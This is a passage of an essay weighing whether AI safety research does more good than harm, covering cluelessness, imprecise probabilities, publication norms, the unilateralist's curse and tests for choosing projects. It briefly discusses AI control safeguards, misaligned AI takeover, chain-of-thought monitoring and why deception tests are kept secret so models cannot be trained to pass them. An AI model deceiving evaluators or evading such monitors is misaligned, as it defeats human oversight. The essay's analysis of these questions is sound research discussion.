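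In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves argues that the effects of an action neither die away nor cancel out. The sum of many independent effects tends to drift further from zero as their number grows, which is also why √k appears in the model of side effects. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping an old woman across the road will make the world better in the end.

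Greaves thinks this doesn't undermine decisions based on expected value. Helping the woman might lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but walking past her might do so in the same way. We have equal reason to believe either story, so the two cancel out when we compare the expected value of helping with that of walking past. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness.

Cluelessness is *complex* when there are specific reasons to expect large effects in each direction and it is unclear how to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to prevent malaria. Saving children's lives changes the size of the future population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Those arguments aren't symmetrical, so nothing justifies giving them equal weight.

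AI safety work belongs in the complex category. For example, there is no equally plausible story in which keeping ChatGPT private would have started the same race. This challenges the weakest assumption in the model, that side effects average zero. If a project's average effect on investment, recruitment and politics isn't zero, and nobody knows whether it is positive or negative, the project's expected value is no longer *b* and may not be positive.

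*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness fails, and that cluelessness is more troubling than Greaves believes. Greaves raises a doubt in the other direction, noting that choosing a degree, taking a job and raising taxes all involve conflicting arguments that nobody knows how to weigh, yet few people find this paralysing. Donors may worry too much, or the definition may miss what is bothering them.

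### When the range includes zero

The standard answer is to make a best guess and act on it. Greaves explores an alternative, *imprecise probabilities*, in which a person whose evidence doesn't favour any one probability keeps a range of them.

The break-even formula can illustrate this. Suppose a project cuts catastrophe risk by 0.2 points but causes one month of acceleration. Suppose also that each lost month adds between 0.02 and 0.5 points of risk, and the evidence doesn't support any particular figure in that range. The project's expected effect then ranges from a 0.18-point reduction in risk to a 0.3-point increase. Someone who refuses to narrow the range can't call the project good, bad or neutral.

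This differs from thinking the project is exactly neutral, because a small improvement isn't enough to decide whether to start it. Suppose the researchers find a way to cut the risk by another 0.1 points. Someone who had given the two extremes equal weight would move from −0.06 to +0.04 and start the project. For someone who kept the full range, the expected value would now run from −0.2 to +0.28, which still includes zero.

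Greaves considers three rules for acting on such a range, and none of them settles whether the researchers should start. The most permissive rule allows any option unless an alternative is better on every probability in the range, so it allows both going ahead and holding back. A strict rule allows an option only if no alternative is better on any probability in the range, so it forbids both. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either is allowed. Greaves thinks this rule comes closest to explaining the discomfort people feel.

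### Possibilities nobody has thought of

In a 2025 series of essays, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that the problem includes more than weighing known arguments, because of *unawareness*, the inability to conceive of many of the possibilities that matter. Even the possibilities people can name are very coarse. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a huge number of possible worlds, and some might be far better than others.

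He doesn't think this undermines ordinary decisions. People understand how eating works and have a long record of doing it safely, so they needn't worry that some unknown consideration makes the next sandwich fatal. They have neither a good understanding of the mechanisms behind the long-run effects of AI safety work nor a record of success with them.

DiGiovanni's main example is work on *AI control*, meaning safeguards that would limit the harm a misaligned AI could do. In his deliberately wild guesses, the work makes a permanent takeover by rogue AI two percentage points less likely and a future run by well-meaning humans one point more likely. With the AI's future valued at 0.7 on his scale, the work does good if the humans' future is worth 2, but does harm if it is worth only 0.2, perhaps because people turn out to be stubborn about philosophy.

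DiGiovanni's first doubt is about whether the goal is good, and the second is about whether the work achieves it. Control research might reduce the chance of an AI takeover by half a percentage point, or it might make companies complacent and increase the chance by the same amount. The break-even formula can account for the second doubt but not the first, because it is based on the assumption that reducing the risk of catastrophe is good.

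DiGiovanni argues that unknown possibilities can't be ignored on the assumption that they are as likely to be good as bad, because people don't discover possibilities at random. They find the ones that interest them, that their friends talk about or that are popular in their community, so the ones they have missed may be mostly good or mostly bad. He thinks nobody knows which, or how large the imbalance is.

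In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session that DiGiovanni held in 2026, someone posted a question on behalf of Anthropic's model Claude about an urn of biased coins. Every coin that favours one side has a partner that favours the other equally, so a coin drawn from the urn has exactly a one-half chance of landing on a given side, however extreme the biases are. The question was why we shouldn't treat unknown possibilities the same way unless somebody can give a reason not to. DiGiovanni agreed about the urn, but thought people could have general reasons to expect a lopsided set of unknowns even if they couldn't name any of those unknowns.

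That seems right, but it doesn't settle how wide the range has to be. The follow-up question was whether such general reasons justify only a limited spread. If so, some projects could still be positive across the whole range.

Another objection is that skilled forecasters regularly beat chance on wars and elections without listing every possible cause. DiGiovanni replies that those events depend on fairly familiar human behaviour, and that forecasters' estimates of AI risk differ by several orders of magnitude. The second point is weaker than the first, because two people can disagree greatly about how likely a catastrophe is and still agree that a project makes it less likely.

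DiGiovanni treats a hunch about the distant future as one more piece of evidence to weigh, and one that may reflect something other than the truth. This is a reply to the argument that even a slight ability to beat chance is enough to act on, since odds of 51 to 49 can justify a great deal. Nobody has any feedback on whether such hunches do better than chance.

One reader asked DiGiovanni whether his view implied that impartial concern for everyone's welfare couldn't rank donating $100 to a charity for shrimp above torturing his family and friends. He said yes, although other moral reasons, such as conscience, clearly forbid the torture. Many people will take this as a sign that his argument contains a mistake, even if they can't identify it.

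Some critics argue instead that people who act on their best guesses do better in practice. *The Learning Trap*, an entry in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument, tries to test this with simulated agents that follow different rules. Such a simulation can only show which rule works better in the world its programmer chose.

### The induction from past reversals

DiGiovanni also argues that if people trying to improve the distant future have repeatedly made discoveries that reversed their view of what would help, more such discoveries are probably still to come.

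The most striking example comes from two of his opponents, Greaves and MacAskill (2021), who argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that many of today's decisions matter most for their effects on the far future. They imagine people in the Middle Ages who held the same view. Such people might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and never considered the benefits of an earlier scientific revolution.

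DiGiovanni adds more recent cases. Campaigners who persuaded people to eat less beef later realized that many might switch to chicken, and it takes far more chickens than cows to produce the same amount of meat. Speeding up technology seems to have been good for people throughout history, but could be disastrous if it mainly speeds up AI. Early efforts to warn about AGI seemed clearly good until they helped inspire the companies now building it.

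Ben West challenged the AGI example during the 2026 session, guessing that most of the early advocates had thought their work might do harm as well as good. Bostrom had named the attention hazard in 2011, and in 2015 someone at an effective altruism conference told West that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was doing net harm for this reason. West would be surprised if Habryka hadn't considered the risk before starting Lightcone. He thought these people knew about the danger but misjudged its size, which is an ordinary mistake and not evidence that unknown considerations would overturn everything.

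West made a similar point about beef, since he had come across the problem with smaller animals very early on, possibly in a 2007 post. He also thought such surprises were becoming rarer. When he joined the effective altruism movement, people often discussed undiscovered causes and considerations that might change everything. Ten years later, they mostly discussed more precise versions of the same ideas. He admitted that the movement might be bad at this kind of research, or that the next big surprise might not have arrived yet.

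DiGiovanni replied that the early advocates knew drawing attention to AGI could backfire, but may have given this risk too little weight because they lacked a detailed picture of how it could happen. He thinks such cases still count towards the induction. He also rejected West's standard for a reversal, which required a confident belief to give way to an equally confident belief in the opposite. If somebody is very unsure but leans towards thinking a project is good, and a new consideration makes them lean the other way, that is already some evidence that the first judgement wasn't robust.

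West makes the stronger case about what people knew. Legg said in 2011 that wider awareness might set off an arms race, which describes fairly precisely what critics think happened. DiGiovanni's reply also risks making the induction impossible to refute, because almost any bad forecast can be blamed on a picture that wasn't detailed enough. But if West is right that clever people knew about the danger, discussed it for years and still got its size badly wrong, today's estimates of known risks may be no better. People can at least try to improve their estimates of a risk they know about, though.

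Another participant thought a movement this young was the wrong place to look for reversals. They suggested gunpowder, which was discovered by people who were searching for eternal life and couldn't have imagined modern war. West found such examples less compelling than they first appear, because research on how long historical effects persist generally finds weaker effects than people expect. If that is true of AI safety work, side effects fade and estimates of the odds that the work does good remain more reliable.

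DiGiovanni thinks enough information and good enough theory could in principle remove cluelessness, though he suspects that even a theory of social movements as good as modern economics wouldn't be enough. He also guesses that the problem is shrinking slightly, because people living through rapid AI progress are better placed than earlier generations to work out what will shape the far future.

### How close to even are the odds?

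Greaves and MacAskill take unawareness seriously but treat it as a kind of ordinary ignorance. Thinking of a new possibility can change an estimate, just as learning a new fact can, but neither shows that it was irrational to act on the earlier estimate. People can put everything they haven't thought of into a catch-all category and give it a probability and a value.

Choosing the value is difficult. If nobody has any basis for choosing it, we are left with a range again, and that range may again include zero. Greaves and MacAskill also think that even someone with imprecise probabilities should favour work on AI risk, because they don't believe any reasonable range of estimates would include a figure as low as one life saved, in expectation, per $100,000. That is hard to accept for every project described as work on AI risk. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was an attempt to reduce AI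 risk, and a reasonable person could think its expected value was negative. The claim is more plausible for a carefully chosen set of projects than for any one of them.

Holden Karnofsky, who joined OpenAI's board under that grant and now works at Anthropic, gives much lower odds that AI safety work does good than most people in the field would like. He discussed those odds with the host Rob Wiblin in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* in July 2025. Wiblin recalled that a decade earlier people often put the odds of doing good at 51 to 49, because their work's effects had to pass through a "pinball machine" for years before they mattered. He asked whether the odds had improved to something like 60 to 40.

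Karnofsky thought the odds of doing good were "worse than 51/49" for anyone trying to improve the long-run future, and that they would approach "50+ε%", where ε is very small, as people learned of more considerations. In the chain model, the chance of a good result drops below 51% after 18 steps that each hold 90% of the time, or after six that each hold 75%.

But many of his reasons have little to do with the number of causal steps, and some of the harms he describes are only one or two steps away. He worries both that AI will take over the world and that the wrong people will, and protecting against one can make the other more likely. An alignment method might draw researchers away from a better one, or convince a company that it has solved the problem. A good safety researcher might annoy the wrong person at the wrong time.

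Karnofsky agreed that odds of 60 to 40 become more reasonable as the intended impact gets smaller, which fits the idea that uncertainty grows with distance. Wiblin thought some safety research might already have such odds if judged over the next 20 to 50 years, though he expected nearly all of it to make no difference.

Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and has a large financial interest in the company, which gives him a reason to exaggerate the good his work does. His low estimate is therefore more credible than a high one would have been, though it is still a judgement and not a calculation. He remains excited about AI safety because he thinks the stakes are enormous, so even a tiny ε could justify a career. DiGiovanni would question how anyone can know that ε is above zero.

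## Practices meant to reduce uncertainty about sign

Researchers who doubt that they can predict the long-run effects of their work still have to decide what to publish and which projects to take on. People in AI safety have proposed several ways to improve those decisions. Most take little effort, but there is little evidence on whether they help.

### Deciding what to publish

A researcher can always publish a result later but can't take it back once it is online, and most people who read machine learning papers don't work on alignment. In April 2023, after H3's designers had used Anthropic's work on induction heads, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* proposed criteria for deciding who should see a new finding.

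By these criteria, the riskiest findings are fundamental insights into how neural networks work, because they can lead to new architectures or training methods. Methods for detecting something inside a model are less risky, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. A researcher with a risky finding would first share it in a private document with a few trusted people. Researchers could post safer work on an AI safety forum or a public preprint site, or present it at a conference to reach the widest audience. Anyone unsure should ask someone more experienced.

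The post also recommends keeping some tests for deception secret, for a reason unrelated to acceleration. If developers know every test, they can train a model until it passes them all. The post also warns against relying on a record of harmless publications. A few findings account for most of the benefit and most of the harm, so five minor papers that caused no trouble are weak evidence that a major one will be harmless.

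Anthropic's work on induction heads produced a fundamental insight, so it would have warranted caution under these criteria. But it probably caused only days of acceleration through H3, and publishing it attracted people to interpretability. One participant in the discussion thought this benefit could be huge. Another replied that the same excitement had led to Hyena, H3's successor, and that invitation-only workshops would have attracted researchers with less risk.

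Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who contributed to the post, thought that what researchers work on matters more than who they share it with. In his view, if publishing a result would do harm, its author should probably have worked on something else. Stephen Casper, another contributor, agreed and added that risky work should go to people who can't profit from it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) went much further in 2018, when it made its new research private by default. Ngo credits MIRI for this in *What just happened?*, because keeping the research private meant giving up prestige. But outsiders couldn't check the work, build on it or judge whether MIRI was being too cautious. In 2020 MIRI said this research had largely failed, so the secrecy probably didn't prevent much harm.

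Soares, who led MIRI at the time, later proposed a compromise in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. Under it, researchers at different organizations would share their findings freely and promise not to use them to advance capabilities. One commenter suggested supporting this with confidentiality agreements, lists of trusted people and a private forum, and accepting that research would be slower. When somebody in the 2023 discussion asked for examples of such an arrangement working across organizations, nobody offered one.

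How much secrecy harms interpretability research depends partly on what kind of progress the field needs. Another commenter on Soares's post argued that it needs good tools as well as big insights, and compared these tools with PyTorch, software that many researchers use to build neural networks. PyTorch improved because thousands of people used it, complained about it and fixed small things, which won't happen with a tool that only 20 trusted people can use.

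### Keeping quiet about chain of thought

The best-known attempt to withhold a single idea involved chain-of-thought prompting. Janus avoided publicizing it. Another person, apparently Leo Gao, urged EleutherAI not to publicize it either, but later doubted that this had made any difference.

His doubt seems justified. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) credits the discovery to one paper from 2021 and two from 2022, so the idea was already in print while some people were trying to keep it quiet. Perhaps few people noticed the first paper, or models weren't yet good enough for the method to help much.

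It is also unclear whether the secrecy would have been good if it had worked. The same paper calls chain of thought a "unique safety opportunity", because a model that reasons in ordinary language is easier to monitor. Anyone who delayed the method may therefore have delayed a safety tool as well as a capability.

People who keep quiet also get very little credit for it, as Kulveit complained. One reader of Ngo's post suggested publishing a *hash* of each withheld idea. A hash is a short code computed from a text. It doesn't reveal the text, but anyone who sees the text later can recompute the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed. Once somebody else published the idea, the people who had withheld it could prove they had thought of it first.

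Another reader had considered doing this with their own ideas, but decided that writing an idea up well enough to prove it was good, perhaps with experiments, took too much effort for something they didn't intend to use. A third thought penalizing harmful work, much as governments tax pollution, would be easier, because anybody can claim credit for things they didn't do.

### The unilateralist's curse

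Keeping an idea secret works only if everyone who has it stays quiet. Suppose several groups make the same discovery, and each publishes if it thinks publication would do more good than harm. The most optimistic group then decides for all of them. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*.

For example, suppose publishing is really worth −1 on some scale. Each group estimates this value with a random error, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A group publishes if its estimate is above zero, so its error has to be greater than +1, which happens with probability 0.16. If the errors are independent,

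*chance that at least one of n groups publishes = 1 − 0.841^n*

The chance is 0.58 with five groups and 0.82 with ten, even though every group is careful and honest.

The remedy is to defer to a group judgement. If the groups share their estimates and all follow the average, their errors partly cancel.

| Number of groups | Chance of a harmful publication if each follows its own estimate | Chance if all follow the average |
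|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.013 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.0008 |

Groups that can't confer can each require a higher estimate before publishing. If five groups publish only when their estimates are above 0.83, the chance of a harmful publication falls back to 0.16. If publishing is really worth +1, at least one of the five will still publish more than 98% of the time. Requiring all five to agree would be much too strict, because they would then publish this good result only 42% of the time.

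Nuclear physicists faced the problem in 1939, when Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to stop publishing on fission. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. The following year Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi to withhold measurements showing that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists had tested less pure graphite, and their programme relied on scarce heavy water. A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* alluded to this episode as a case where withholding made sense. But it involved one fact and a few laboratories, whereas thousands of people could discover most ideas in machine learning.

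Averaging is also harder in practice than in the example. Asking ten groups whether to publish an idea reveals it to any that didn't already have it. And if all ten have picked up the same mistaken belief from the same essay, averaging won't cancel their errors. In the extreme case where every group makes an identical error, the chance of a harmful publication is 0.16 whether they confer or not.

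### Tests to apply before starting

Marks tests his own motives by asking whether he would be happy for every AI developer to have his research. But this test doesn't detect whether the research speeds up AI development. Christiano would have passed it, because he published his work on RLHF for any developer to use. Marks would also like AI companies to be required to devote a substantial share of their computing to research that they make public.

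Ngo compared today's AI companies to the countries that armed themselves before the First World War. Marks replied that some safety researchers might be more like medics, or like engineers who improve weapons targeting to spare civilians, knowing that this also helps their army fight. Ngo liked the engineer comparison. He said such engineers would also have trouble publishing their results, which he thought was closely related to Marks's own difficulty in publishing.

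Ngo's test is to assume you are choosing for a much wider group than yourself. Other people may copy you, or make the same decision for the same reasons, and he thinks it is worse to underestimate your influence than to overestimate it. He expects people who apply the test to be less willing to join a harmful organization to limit the damage it does, or to justify racing by saying they are the good guys.

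Another reader used the same reasoning to reach the opposite conclusion. The reader imagined that 15 years ago everyone worried about extinction had given up work that might advance AI. Google, Facebook, Nvidia and many universities would have carried on, though more slowly. No head of a leading AI company would have warned about extinction, and anybody who raised the subject with senators would have looked like an outsider. The reader thought this world would be worse, and that people who fear AI should therefore be among those who build it. Somebody else pointed out that the reader was applying Ngo's own test.

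Considering many people who make the same choice, rather than one, doesn't by itself change whether the choice is good or bad. Suppose one person who takes a job at an AI company brings AGI forward by a day and gains a little influence over safety. If a hundred people do the same, and both effects grow a hundredfold, the job is as good or bad a choice as before. That changes only if one effect grows faster than the other.

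Ngo has reason to think acceleration grows faster, because safety-minded people can't replace one another if they all refuse the job. The other reader could argue that influence grows faster, since one worried employee may achieve nothing while a company run by worried people can get a government's attention. The test is useful for identifying these questions but doesn't settle them.

One participant also thought that Ngo's concern about rationalization should lead him to use ordinary economic reasoning about the effect of one extra person. That reasoning has well-known methods, so others can check it more easily. Nobody has a standard way to measure how closely one person's decision is tied to other people's, so it is easy to choose a convenient answer.

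Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, proposed a third test in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*. The test is whether the people in charge would insist on a solution anyway. Company leaders and policymakers can understand a *legible* problem, so they are unlikely to allow the release of a system that still has it. An *illegible* problem is obscure or hard to understand, so they may allow the release even if the problem is unsolved. Forethought's *Could AI help solve philosophy* describes illegible problems as crucially important but overlooked by almost everyone. Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has little value or even does harm, because it brings AGI closer while the illegible problems remain unsolved. Raemon's argument about visible problems draws on this.

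Suppose a company will release a powerful model as soon as somebody fixes a visible fault, which will take 24 months. Meanwhile, other researchers make one unit of progress a month on a danger the company hasn't noticed. A safety researcher who gets the fault fixed four months early reduces that progress from 24 units to 20. But if the company was going to release the model in month 20 with or without the fault, the researcher has made the release safer without reducing that progress.

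Dai's test therefore depends on companies being willing to wait, and their weakened commitments to pause suggest that they often won't.

This table applies the three tests to four kinds of research. The answers are rough judgements, and they are easier to give now than when the research was done.

| Research | Happy for every developer to have it? (Marks) | Happy for everyone in a similar position to do it? (Ngo) | Would companies have neglected it? (Dai) |
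|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Doubtful, since three groups built rival chatbots | No, because it improved products |
| Scaling up to GPT-3 | No, because Amodei wanted a lead | No, because it would start a race | Only for a year or two |
| Induction heads | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Automated alignment research | Mostly | Only if enough AI labour goes to safety | Partly |

Scaling research does worst on these tests, and it is also among the research with the strongest evidence of having sped up AI progress. The work on induction heads does best, although it helped H3's designers. Marks's test is the only one that RLHF clearly passes, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would have gone ahead with RLHF.

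### Predictions, retrospectives and measurements

Ngo also wants people to say in advance which beliefs a decision depends on. If events disprove those beliefs, they should admit it or explain publicly why they now have different reasons. He prefers individuals to do this because nobody feels responsible for a group statement. His example is Anthropic's early intention not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ngo argues that if Amodei had discussed it publicly, the company's staff and the wider field could have responded more easily when Anthropic changed course.

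Such statements help only if other people can check them. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results on models much smaller than GPT-3. If he had published a forecast with a model size and a date, people would have seen fairly early that the plan was in trouble. Ngo's own standard is harder to check. He thinks research is reliably valuable if it aims at deep scientific understanding and the researchers have high integrity, but a researcher's critics and friends may disagree about both.

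Few influential people have published a retrospective on their work. Ngo gives Christiano some credit for his account of RLHF but finds the account defensive. The closest thing Ngo has found from Geoffrey Irving is a post about leaving industry for Britain's AI Security Institute. Irving thought the arguments for doing safety work inside AI companies were often correct, but "found them uneasy to live in day to day".

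There is some evidence that retrospectives help. Christiano's led to the exchange in which he and Habryka narrowed their disagreement to a matter of weeks, and readers of Ngo's history got him to correct his claims about Amodei and InstructGPT. Neither retrospective settled whether the work it examined had done more good than harm.

Retrospectives also have the unfortunate side effect of sparing people who wrote less from criticism. Ngo says he can trace what went wrong because Christiano recorded his thinking in so much detail, and that other people influenced events in ways that are harder to follow. Christiano therefore gets much of the criticism. Marks also says that the effects of doing something are easier to observe than the effects of not doing it, so people looking back will tend to overrate action.

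Ren and colleagues recommended a more mechanical check for benchmarks, which is to report how closely scores correlate with general capabilities. One of them repeated this advice in a comment on Ngo's post, arguing that intuitive arguments about alignment had been a poor guide to experimental results. The check takes little extra work for anyone who already tests many models, but it doesn't apply to decisions such as whether to found a company.

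### Firm rules against advancing capabilities

All these practices still rely on people's judgement, which Ngo thinks is what went wrong. A firm rule such as "do not advance capabilities" makes it harder for people to make excuses.

*A note about differential technological development* rejects the common defence that a project is good because it advances alignment more than capabilities. It argues that most such projects do more harm than good, because some research has to happen in sequence and adding people doesn't speed it up much. In the post's simplified model, if AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is "a death sentence", even if the world gets 900 years' worth of other research in exchange.

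That conclusion follows if the sequential research needs 25 years, since only 24 are left. But if it needs 20 years, losing two does no harm, and if it needs 40, time would have run out anyway. If the requirement is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50 years, losing two adds four percentage points of risk, or about 0.17 points for each month lost. That is a serious increase, but a large enough safety benefit could outweigh it, so the argument supports caution better than it supports an absolute rule.

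Marks thinks restricting which questions researchers can ask is bad for science, because anyone studying alignment will keep running into questions about capabilities. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a model makes plans may learn both how to catch it deceiving people and how to make it plan better. Doing the research in secret avoids the restriction, but Marks thinks secrecy holds science back in other ways. Nanda similarly calls "do no harm" an unrealistically high standard for interpretability.

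Ngo told Marks that he doesn't endorse such restrictions, and he welcomes research into surprising behaviour in neural networks even when it is relevant to capabilities. He wants a norm that when people justify their work with counterfactuals that are very hard to evaluate, the community assumes by default that they are rationalizing, unless they have shown a lot of integrity, for instance by criticizing their own employer.

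One reader replied that this norm would require too much conformity and rule out too many promising plans. They preferred a community where people honestly try to work out the effects of their actions, even though some will fool themselves. The norm would also favour people who have had a chance to prove their integrity in public. Kulveit pointed out that the best-known examples of such people joined an AI company first and became famous by leaving, while somebody who had never joined would have trouble getting noticed.

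Ngo also sketched a way to sort research by its distance from the main problem. Type 1 work tackles the hard parts of alignment directly, type 2 aims to produce more type 1 work, and type 3 aims to produce more type 2 work. By his account, Christiano's early theory was type 1, his work on RLHF was type 2, and Amodei's scaling was type 3. A funder could require stronger evidence the further a project is from type 1. This would be less strict than banning capabilities research, and it would target the long chains of justification that Ngo distrusts. He admits that the categories are crude, and people would disagree about which parts of alignment are the hard ones.

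A rule also binds only the people who accept it. A commenter on Soares's post worried that if cautious researchers hold back, the fastest progress will come from people who think more capable AI will be aligned automatically.

### Keeping options open

A more modest approach is to avoid irreversible decisions. Suppose publishing a result is equally likely to be worth +2 or −2, and waiting a year will reveal which but halve any benefit. Publishing now has an expected value of zero. Waiting has an expected value of +0.5, because half the time the result is good and the researcher publishes it for a gain of 1, and otherwise the researcher keeps it private, for a value of zero.

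Greaves and MacAskill extend this reasoning to humanity, and favour preventing outcomes that would permanently limit what later generations can do. DiGiovanni doubts that this escapes the problem of unawareness. Keeping options open is good only if the people who inherit them will use them well, and nobody can be sure which actions keep them open. Giving later generations more knowledge or money doesn't solve this either, because if we can't tell whether their existence will make the world better overall, we can't tell whether giving them more power will.

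If a researcher delays publishing for a year and the sign of the work is still unclear, the delay has achieved nothing, and somebody else may have published in the meantime. Waiting is more reasonable when there is a particular fact to learn, such as whether a new method makes small models more capable. A researcher can find that out in a few months, but will still not know whether a slightly earlier AGI would be good or bad for the far future.
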